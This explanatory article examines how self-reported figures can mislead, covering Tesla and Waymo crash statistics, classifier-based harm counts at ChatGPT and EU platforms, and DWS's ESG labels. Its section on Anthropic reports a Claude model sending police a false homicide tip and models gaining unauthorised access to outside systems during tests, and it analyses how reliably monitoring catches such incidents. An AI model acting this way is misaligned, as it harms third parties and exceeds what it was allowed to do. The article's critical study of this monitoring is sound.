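When a driver takes over and crashes anyway, Tesla counts the crash only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, gives some idea of the difference. It describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later, so Tesla would have counted them, but it could have missed the other 12.

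### Crashes that never reach Tesla

The same investigation found that Tesla's crash data are incomplete. A car can notify Tesla of a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives the crash. Tesla also receives data mostly for crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged for which Tesla had received no telemetry, and concluded that the true crash rate was uncertain.

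If a crash is equally likely to break the car's antenna with FSD on or off, the missing crashes lower both of Tesla's crash rates by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. They still distort the comparison with the US average, which comes from police-reported crashes. They could also distort the comparison within Tesla's fleet if crashes with the software engaged tend to be more violent. NHTSA's investigators found that crashes were often severe when neither Autopilot nor an inattentive driver reacted to an obstacle.

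In October 2025, Tesla froze its collision data for a months-long audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The audit checked whether Tesla had attributed collisions to the right system, counted any twice, and matched them to the vehicles' telemetry. This makes simple errors in the dashboard less likely. But matching collisions to telemetry can't reveal a crash that sent no telemetry, and a correct count doesn't make the two groups of drivers comparable.

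Outsiders in the United States have less data to work with. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained to NHTSA in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that the agency collects crash reports without requiring companies to report how many miles they drove. They also wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details as confidential business information. NHTSA has described its reporting system as an early warning of defects and never meant it to produce safety rankings. When Reuters asked about Tesla's claims, NHTSA referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, and the commission declined to comment.

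### What Waymo does differently

Waymo compares its driverless cars with people driving in the same cities, and adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods its cars use. It counts the same outcomes for both, such as airbag deployments or serious injuries. Carrier Management reports that Waymo also publishes peer-reviewed research with outside researchers and describes the weaknesses of its data. Koopman cites Waymo's figure of 79% fewer crashes with airbag deployment than human drivers, and Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million driverless miles. But Waymo's staff take part in this research, and peer reviewers can assess its method without being able to check the logs.

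The same *Fortune* article quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. Much better evidence has since come from researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a group funded by car insurers, who examined the crash reports that robotaxi companies had to file with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that they first removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes. The companies had to report even trivial crashes, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park, whereas people leave about half of theirs unreported. The researchers therefore kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have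 reported to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 crashes, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

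This is stronger evidence than Tesla's, although most of the data came from the company. The law required Waymo to report its crashes, and outsiders decided which ones counted, so Waymo volunteered only its mileage. Its cars would have been no safer than human drivers only if the company had driven about 16 million miles and claimed 50 million. The bigger doubts are whether the researchers judged correctly which crashes people would report, and whether the results will hold as Waymo expands into new cities. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

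Comparing crashes counted under different thresholds can also make a company look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's Austin robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver. But a reported crash can be too gentle to meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision, so some of the 14 may not belong in the comparison.

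### Claims that other people file

Insurance claims offer another way to check a company's log. If a robotaxi dents someone's car, the owner has a financial reason to file a claim, whatever the robotaxi's sensors recorded. The insurer also has reasons to investigate the claim and keep an accurate record. Because the insurer holds that record, the robotaxi company can't exclude a collision from it by raising its threshold for what counts as a crash, or by deciding that a collision five seconds after a takeover doesn't count.

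Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have jointly compared Waymo's liability claims with those against human drivers. For Tesla, Koopman points to IIHS data in which the cars' record on insurance losses for injuries and medical claims is unimpressive. Those losses cover all driving in a Tesla, though, so they can't isolate the effect of FSD. Koopman also suggests that Tesla, which sells car insurance, could use its own policies to estimate injury and death rates.

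A company still has some influence over insurance claim rates. It can pay for a dent directly before anyone involves an insurer, and it usually supplies the mileage used to calculate the rates. Its cameras may also help it win disputes about fault, which would reduce its liability without preventing any crashes. Claims can also make its cars look less safe than they are, since people may be quicker to seek money from a rich technology company than from another driver. Serious injury claims can take years to settle, so the latest figures are always incomplete.

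### What a record without crashes can show

A clean driving record, like a clean filter log, is better evidence the more chances there were to fail. Suppose that each mile carries the same small probability p of a death, independently of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

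(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a fleet drives some distance without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about three divided by that distance, which statisticians call the rule of three. RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. If human drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that it is no deadlier than they are. Waymo's 127 million miles would be too few even if nobody had died, because the upper bound would still be 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Studies of Waymo therefore rely on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to compare.

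Tesla's robotaxis have driven far fewer miles. In July 2026 the company's AI chief said that they had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" means a major collision, then by the rule of three the robotaxis could still be having one as often as every 127,000 miles, while Tesla puts the US average at one every 660,000. A fleet that drove exactly as well as the average American would have a 56% chance of the same clean record, and a fleet ten times safer would have a 94% chance, so the record favors the safer fleet by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7.

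The claim may also depend partly on the word "notable". In the federal reports, Motorhead counted three crashes a month involving Tesla's driverless cars from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. By then, the cars had driven nearly 2 million miles.

Supervised FSD has the opposite problem. Tesla's customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with it by February 2026. At the rate RAND used, ordinary driving over that distance would involve about 89 deaths, which is enough to compare death rates after allowing for the kinds of road. But Tesla says it doesn't publish a separate count of deaths because its automatic crash reports don't record whether anyone died. Outsiders have to look for deaths in the redacted federal filings. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more that came to light in November. Unless the filings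 show whether Autopilot or FSD was on, nobody outside Tesla can calculate FSD's death rate.

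## ChatGPT and content platforms: harm counted by the company's own classifiers

A harmful conversation with a chatbot, unlike a car crash, may leave no evidence outside the company's logs. People can't read millions of conversations, so companies use classifiers to count the harmful ones. The count depends on the classifier's mistakes as well as on how many conversations were harmful.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 chats in a week, of which 5,000 are harmful. The classifier catches 60% of the harmful chats, or 3,000, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 995,000, or 995, for a total of 3,995. That total is fairly close to 5,000 only because the false alarms offset about half of the 2,000 harmful chats the classifier missed. If the company blocks the flagged chats and checks the rest with the same classifier, it will find no harm, although 2,000 harmful chats got through.

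If the company switches to a cheaper classifier that catches only 30% of harmful chats, it will flag 2,495 chats. The company could then announce a 38% fall in harmful chats even though the chats had not changed. A better classifier that caught 90% would flag 5,495, so spending money to find more harm would make the product appear more dangerous.

### Correcting the count

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the count. It uses the classifier's sensitivity, also called recall, which is the share of harmful chats it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless chats it leaves alone. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, the flagged rate is the sum of the harmful chats caught and the harmless chats wrongly flagged, each as a share of all chats. Solving for the true rate gives:

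true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first classifier, this is (0.003995 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.5%, which is correct. The cheaper classifier's figures also give 0.5%.

The company can't learn either error rate from the classifier alone. It needs people, or some other independent method, to label a sample of chats. Reviewers who read only flagged chats will find that 75% are harmful (the classifier's precision), but they will learn nothing about the harmful chats it missed. To find those, they have to read unflagged chats, of which only about one in 500 is harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 would expect to find about two.

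When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the estimated rate of harm. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless chats instead of 0.1%, the same 3,995 flags imply a true rate of 0.17%, a third of the earlier estimate. If the assumed false-alarm rate is higher than the flagged rate, the formula gives a negative number of harmful chats. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this limitation for medical screening.

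The correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns, and flagged nothing on one dataset. As a rough illustration, the study calculates that if such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. A reported rate near zero would give almost no information about the true rate.

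### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes the company's "taxonomies", detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

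OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these figures significantly, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a test that catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 will flag ten healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI did not publish its system's precision or recall, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for errors. If the 0.07% is a raw count from a system that catches half of the real cases and raises no false alarms, the true figure is 0.14%, or 1.1 million people. If the system still catches half of the real cases but wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, the true figure is 0.04%, or about 320,000.

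These rates describe the users, not how well ChatGPT answered them. OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence that an October update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, had improved its answers.

| Evidence | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired answers in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Acceptable answers in automated tests, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
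| Fall in undesired answers as judged by clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The figures for real traffic are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI gave only percentage reductions, so outsiders can't tell whether undesired answers fell from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. The reductions are reliable only if the grader has the same error rates for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies a similar assumption behind reusing one set of measured error rates for several models. Suppose the old model gives 1,000 bad answers and the grader catches 80% of them, while the new model gives 560 subtler ones and the grader catches half. The grader's count would fall by 65%, from 800 to 280, but the actual number of bad answers would fall by only 44%.

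Another reason the automated tests exaggerate the improvement is how OpenAI chose the questions. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that language models graded the answers, and that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each failed a fifth of all questions, and one model's failures didn't help predict the other's, then on a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 80%. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The tests help find faults to fix, but are much less useful for estimating how many remain.

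The clinicians provide the most independent evidence. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the work, and some of the psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the new and older models. Some of the larger group also wrote ideal answers or advised OpenAI, and the company didn't say whether the raters were different people. The raters agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. That agreement is hard to judge without knowing how many answers they rejected, because two people rejecting answers at random would agree 50% of the time if each rejected half, but 68% if each rejected a fifth.

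The clinicians' ratings are decent evidence that the new model was better than GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They don't confirm the advertised improvement of 65% to 80%, which is relative to a different model. OpenAI measured that improvement with the same taxonomies it used to train the model. A model could learn to score well on the taxonomies without improving as much for people in crisis.

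OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the conversations, since they contain some of the most private things people write. But it could have published its error rates, the sample sizes used to estimate them and the share of undesired answers without exposing anyone. Outside clinicians could also have labelled a random sample of conversations under a confidentiality agreement.

A later update didn't make the trend easier to follow. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, the model's "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in internal tests. It doesn't give the starting score, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It also includes no new estimates of how many users were in distress. OpenAI had already cautioned in 2025 that future measurements might not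 be comparable with past ones because its tools would change.

### Two public records of the same decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to publish some of the error rates that OpenAI left out. A platform must send a "statement of reasons" to a public Transparency Database whenever it restricts a user's content or account, and must publish periodic reports with totals. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must include indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy in those reports. The platforms label their own decisions in both the database and the reports, but outsiders can at least compare the two.

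*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early comparison, found that a "remarkable fraction" of the database was inconsistent and that X had the most inconsistencies. In response to problems like these, the European Commission introduced common templates for the reports from July 2025 and adjusted the database to match.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested whether this had worked. They compared all 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the first reports to use the new templates. The table shows the actions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms and conditions, and its own assessment of its automated moderation.

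| Platform | Actions in database, millions | Actions in own report, millions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 84% | 94% | 95% |
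| X | None | 20.87 | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 | 29.95 | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |

The two counts should be about the same. They are close for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, but YouTube reported about 180 times as many actions as it entered in the database. For actions that began with someone flagging illegal content, Snapchat entered about 1.76 million in the database but only 2,961 in its report.

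The labels conflict too. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single database entry as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, even though it claimed to have handled almost all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. They can't establish the cause of the discrepancies, which could be errors, different readings of the rules, different counting periods or separate teams that don't coordinate.

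The error rates are even harder to interpret. Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier labels correctly, so it is almost useless when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.5% accurate. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92%, but by its own figures, its system caught only about one or two of every thousand items that broke the rules. For ads, YouTube reported a recall (the share of rule-breaking items caught) of 99.96%.

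A platform's recall also depends on the content it uses for the test. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same items, they reveal what share of those items broke the rules:

share breaking the rules = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The share of rule-breaking posts in the sample is about 1% for YouTube and less than 1% for Facebook, which is plausible for a broad sample. It is about 75% for X and Pinterest and 96% for TikTok. Most posts on these platforms surely don't break the rules, so these samples probably came largely from posts already flagged as suspicious. Such a sample would leave out most of the harmful posts that nobody noticed, which would make recall look high. Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore be more realistic than TikTok's 93.8%. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because its precision and recall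 would require an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reports.

Even the user counts that outsiders need to calculate rates can be wrong. YouTube's figures implied 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google complained that the Commission had not explained precisely how to count users.

Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define terms such as "solely automated" more clearly and to check files automatically before platforms publish them. The Commission has also opened formal proceedings against several major platforms, partly over alleged transparency failures. Better enforcement would make the two records agree more often, but agreement wouldn't prove they were complete, because comparing them can't reveal an action that a platform left out of both or a harmful post that it never acted on. Still, the law enabled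 three researchers to discover that a company's numbers conflict, while nobody outside OpenAI can check its figures on distressed users this way.

### A false tip in an unread log

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites during tests and internal use. In one, a model that was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 July, and that the police didn't know until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police put the delay in detecting and reporting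 the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable".

Both the police and Anthropic had a record of the tip, and for weeks nobody acted on either record. The spam label was correct and kept the tip from reaching investigators, but it also gave the police no reason to look for the sender. At Anthropic, a simple check against the model's instructions might have found nothing wrong, because they prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. During those weeks, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no false police reports by its models, but as evidence that there were none, the statement would have had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

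The disclosure is much better evidence because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for openness, and any of the agencies it notified could have gone public, but neither fact gives it a reason to invent a false tip to the police.

The parts of the disclosure that favour the company call for more caution. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases found so far as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police account supports that description in the case of the tip, which never reached an investigator. Outsiders can't easily check the other cases because Anthropic didn't name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Even an honest account of the incidents a company found is weak evidence about how many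 it missed.

In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this scan missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered them in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

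People could not have done this search by hand, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 770 working years. But the company used one of its own models to look for misconduct by its models, so the result depends on that model's recall, the share of incidents it catches. Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence of high recall. A model that catches just 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, and these four may have been unusually easy to recognise because the same partner built all the tests they came from. The result also depends on what counts as severe. Anthropic considers the cases it disclosed in October, including the police tip, significantly less severe than the four incidents, so they don't contradict its September statement that it had found no others as bad.

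Reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts would not rule out a large number of missed incidents. If people read 3,000 of the 472 million that the initial scan set aside and found nothing, there could still, by the rule of three, be incidents in as many as one of every 1,000, or 472,000 in all. Anthropic could learn more by planting invented incidents among real transcripts and counting how many its monitoring catches. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". If the monitoring caught 98 of 100 planted incidents, Anthropic could be fairly confident that it catches at least 94% of incidents of those kinds, but not of kinds that nobody had thought to plant.

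## DWS and sustainable investing: when an internal label becomes a public figure

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting describes how a company handles matters such as carbon emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. Fund managers use these reports to choose investments, and they also publish figures on how much of their clients' money they invest with ESG in mind.

Some of those figures come from labels that the fund manager defines and applies itself. Such a label can mislead people who take it to mean something else, even if it has none of the errors that classifiers make. This happened at DWS, a Frankfurt fund manager 79% owned by Deutsche Bank.

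### What "ESG integrated" meant

According to DWS's *Annual Report* for 2020, the company managed €793 billion at the end of that year, of which €459 billion (58%) was "ESG integrated". Of that €459 billion, €396 billion was in actively managed portfolios and the rest was in property, infrastructure and similar assets.

DWS bought ESG data from several outside firms, and a system called the ESG Engine combined them into ratings from A to F. DWS labelled an actively managed strategy "integrated" if these data covered more than 90% of the portfolio. A portfolio could pass this test even if its holdings were rated F and its manager never looked at the ratings. DWS policy also required analysts and managers to consider ESG factors, but the test didn't measure whether they did.

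DWS's active teams managed about €520 billion, and roughly 90% of that was either labeled "ESG integrated" or held in products with a dedicated ESG strategy. A client who heard that a DWS fund was ESG integrated therefore learned little more than that the fund was actively managed.

In DWS's defence, the annual report gave the 90% test three pages before the total. It described integration as a way to improve estimates of risk and return, not as a promise to avoid polluters. It also separately listed the €75.6 billion in dedicated ESG products, which had specific rules about what they could buy. But "€459 billion" is much easier to repeat than its definition, and DWS told investors in the same report that it had placed ESG "at the heart of everything that we do".

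### Fixler's allegations

DWS hired Desiree Fixler as its group sustainability officer in August 2020 and dismissed her on 11 March 2021, the day before it published its annual report. Fox Business' *Fired executive says Deutsche Bank’s DWS overstated sustainable-investing efforts*, a Wall Street Journal article from August 2021, reports her allegations that DWS had misrepresented its ESG capabilities and ignored her objections to the draft report, including to the amount of assets it counted as ESG-integrated.

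The Journal had also seen internal documents. In January 2021 the head of research emailed the chief investment officer about ESG integration, writing, "We do risk management, and we do it badly." An assessment the next month found that "only a small fraction of the investment platform applies ESG integration", and that nobody could quantify or verify integration for key asset classes.

These documents are stronger evidence than Fixler's account because she was suing DWS for unfair dismissal, while the employees who wrote them still worked there and were writing to colleagues. But those employees may have dwelt on the weaknesses to win more resources. The head of ESG products, who led the assessment, said it had also listed several strengths, and the head of research said he had been raising problems common to the whole industry.

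*Deutsche Bank’s DWS rejects claims it overstated ESG assets* (InvestmentNews, 2021) reports that DWS "firmly" rejected the allegations and said it had always distinguished integrated assets from dedicated ones. DWS added that an outside firm had investigated a complaint from Fixler and found no substance to it. DWS shares fell by as much as 14.2% in a day on the news that US and German authorities were looking into her claims.

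DWS also defended the annual report by saying that KPMG had audited it. KPMG had audited the accounts but gave only limited assurance, the weaker of the two levels, on the non-financial sections. DWS marked those sections with square brackets, and the pages with the €459 billion figure have a bracketed heading. KPMG's opinion on the bracketed sections was unqualified.

### A smaller figure under a new definition

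DWS reported €115 billion of ESG assets for the end of 2021. ETF Stream's *Fixler won the battle on ESG against DWS, Robert Eccles says* calls this a 75% fall from before the allegations surfaced. The arithmetic is right, but the earlier figure and the €115 billion measure different things.

| Label | Main test | Assets | Share of all DWS assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESG integrated, end of 2020 | Active management and ESG data on over 90% of the portfolio | €459 billion | 58% |
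| Dedicated ESG, end of 2020 | Specific ESG rules on what the product can hold | €75.6 billion | 10% |
| ESG, end of 2021 | EU disclosure categories, ESG filters and industry guidelines | €115 billion | 12% |

The new figure is 52% higher than the previous year's figure for dedicated assets. The definitions behind these two figures also differ, though by less than in the first comparison. Neither percentage shows how much DWS's investments changed.

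DWS (2022) attributed the new classification to regulation, market standards and internal developments. The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, which began to apply in March 2021, has separate categories for funds that promote environmental or social characteristics (Article 8) and funds whose objective is sustainable investment (Article 9). DWS first counted every product in either category as ESG, then tightened its filters in the second half of the year. It had introduced the new framework in its 2021 interim report, due on 28 July, just before Fixler's allegations became public. She had already raised them inside the company, so the timing doesn't show whether she or the regulation prompted the change.

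The new criteria were better because outsiders had written some of them. Fund managers still had a good deal of discretion, because the EU designed Articles 8 and 9 as disclosure rules and managers decide which article a fund falls under.

### What the SEC found

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined whether staff at DWS's American subsidiary followed the company's policy. Its order, *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), covers mutual funds and client accounts that the subsidiary marketed as ESG integrated. The subsidiary had put the policy on its website and cited its research requirements in answers to more than a dozen prospective clients. The SEC found that the subsidiary had failed to adequately implement parts of the policy from August 2018, and that it had no procedures to ensure its public statements about the policy were accurate.

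Some senior portfolio managers didn't know about the policy, or weren't sure that it applied to them. In 2018 and 2019 the compliance-checking team was one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional informal checks. The policy required supervisors to monitor the ESG comments in analysts' research notes, but gave no instructions for notes without any such comments. Some supervisors thought the monitoring was the Frankfurt team's job.

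DWS's records could not have established whether its analysts considered ESG factors. The template for research reports included the ESG Engine's ratings, but until September 2021 it did not require analysts to record which ESG factors they had considered. A rating appeared in the report whether or not the analyst had considered it, so its presence was not evidence that they had. DWS also had no formal process for confirming that anyone consulted the ratings before making a decision.

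In late 2020 the team in Frankfurt checked a sample of that year's notes and found that only about 54% of those on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. These percentages don't show how often analysts considered ESG, since an analyst could think about a company's pollution without writing it down, or add a sentence about it after making up her mind. The SEC more cautiously concluded that senior management "could not actually know" whether staff were consistently following the policy, a finding that was in some ways worse for DWS. Even after seeing the results, the subsidiary left the policy on its website and kept giving prospective clients the same answers.

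One misstatement appeared in a magazine article that the subsidiary paid for. A senior executive said of the ESG Engine that "every DWS investment team uses it to make investment decisions for their portfolio". The company's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most" before publication, but the change never reached the printed version, and nobody at the subsidiary noticed. A record of the review would have shown that the control caught the problem, even though the public read the uncorrected sentence.

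The subsidiary agreed to a censure and a $19 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The order calls the violations wilful, but here that means only that the company knew what it was doing, and negligence is enough to break these rules. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) also announced a $6 million penalty for unrelated failures, so the often quoted total of $25 million overstates the ESG penalty. The law firm Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG* points out that $19 million was far more than the $4 million Goldman Sachs's fund arm had paid in a similar case.

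The SEC penalised DWS for describing a procedure that the firm could not show its staff were using. The order doesn't mention the €459 billion, and the SEC did not find that the funds held worse companies than they would have if everyone had followed the policy. According to Stradley Ronon, DWS stressed that the SEC had alleged no material misstatement in the firm's financial disclosures or fund prospectuses.

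### What the Frankfurt prosecutors found

German police and prosecutors raided DWS and Deutsche Bank in 2022, and DWS's chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, resigned. The prosecutors said at the time that they had indications DWS had considered ESG factors in only a minority of investments, contrary to the funds' sales prospectuses. Their final case was based on broader advertising claims and ended in April 2025 with a €25 million fine.

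IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that the fine covered mid-2020 to the end of January 2023. During that time, DWS advertised itself as a "leader" in ESG and called ESG "an integral part of our DNA". The prosecutors found that these statements did not match reality because DWS was still partway through a transformation. They also criticized DWS for not monitoring the situation carefully enough, according to Claims Journal (2025). They based the size of the fine on Deutsche Bank's total revenue, according to Banking Dive, so it is a poor measure of the harm to investors.

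DWS (2025) accepted the fine. It said the prosecutors had identified a "negligent infringement" involving past deficits in its ESG documentation, controls and marketing, and it acknowledged that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant". DWS conceded more here than it had to the SEC, but it did not admit that the €459 billion figure was wrong.

The outcome fairly strongly vindicates Fixler's complaint that DWS's practice fell short of its public image, though neither authority's published findings establish that DWS misapplied its 90% test. *DWS was not the only one to lay it on too thick*, an opinion piece in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, argues that DWS deserved a large fine for its exaggerated claims, but that the prosecutors also went too far in how they handled the investigation.

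### Why outside ratings don't repair the label

Ratings from outside firms might not solve the problem, even though DWS can't adjust them, because DWS's own ratings already drew on outside data. Fixler noticed that the ESG Engine had given Wirecard, a German payments company, a B for business ethics, the second-highest grade. Wirecard kept the B until June 2020, when it collapsed after admitting that about $2 billion of its cash did not exist. The grade fell to F in July. By then the *Financial Times* had published months of fraud allegations, and an auditor Wirecard had hired had reported in April that it could not verify the cash. DWS's own funds had cut their holdings after that report. DWS said that the score came from industry-standard data.

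Raters' disagreement about ordinary companies is more revealing than the case of Wirecard, which was a fraud and therefore hard to rate. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six major raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. For 924 companies that all six rated in 2014, the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores moved in perfect step, and 0 would mean they had no linear relation. Credit ratings from different agencies typically have correlations above 0.9.

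If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that a company in the top half of one rater's list has about a 68% chance of being in the top half of another's. That chance would be 50% if the lists were unrelated and about 86% if the correlation were 0.9. A fund manager who can choose among six raters therefore has a good chance of finding one that rates her portfolio highly. Agreement was weakest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30.

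To find out why the raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted their 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as labour practices and water use. They then estimated how much weight each rater in effect gave to each category. If s is a company's score in a category and w is the category's weight, the rating is roughly

rating = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Two raters can disagree about which categories to include in the overall score (scope), how to score a company in the same category (measurement), or how much each category matters (weights). The researchers adjusted for these differences one at a time to see how much of the gap between ratings each explained.

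| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One rater counts lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | One rater gives carbon emissions twice the weight that another does | 6% |

Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement between raters, which is a problem for investors. An investor who disagrees with a rater's priorities can reweight the category scores herself, but she can't easily correct a score for labour practices that measures the wrong thing. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater with a good overall opinion of a company tends to give it better scores in individual categories. High marks in ten categories from one rater are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent judgements.

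Some of this disagreement is legitimate. An investor who worries about lawsuits and one who worries about river pollution may want different ratings of the same factory. The figures are also from 2014, and raters have since changed their methods. An EU regulation that began to apply in July 2026 requires raters to disclose more about their methods, but not to measure labour practices in the same way. The disclosures should make differences in scope easier to see.

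### What ISSA 5000 requires

A rater judges how well a company behaves, whereas an assurance practitioner checks whether the company's report is accurate under its stated criteria. In November 2024, the IAASB published ISSA 5000, its first general standard for assuring sustainability reports. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so many companies will first encounter it with their 2027 reports, though practitioners may use it earlier. Practitioners need not be accountants, but they must follow ethical and quality-management rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

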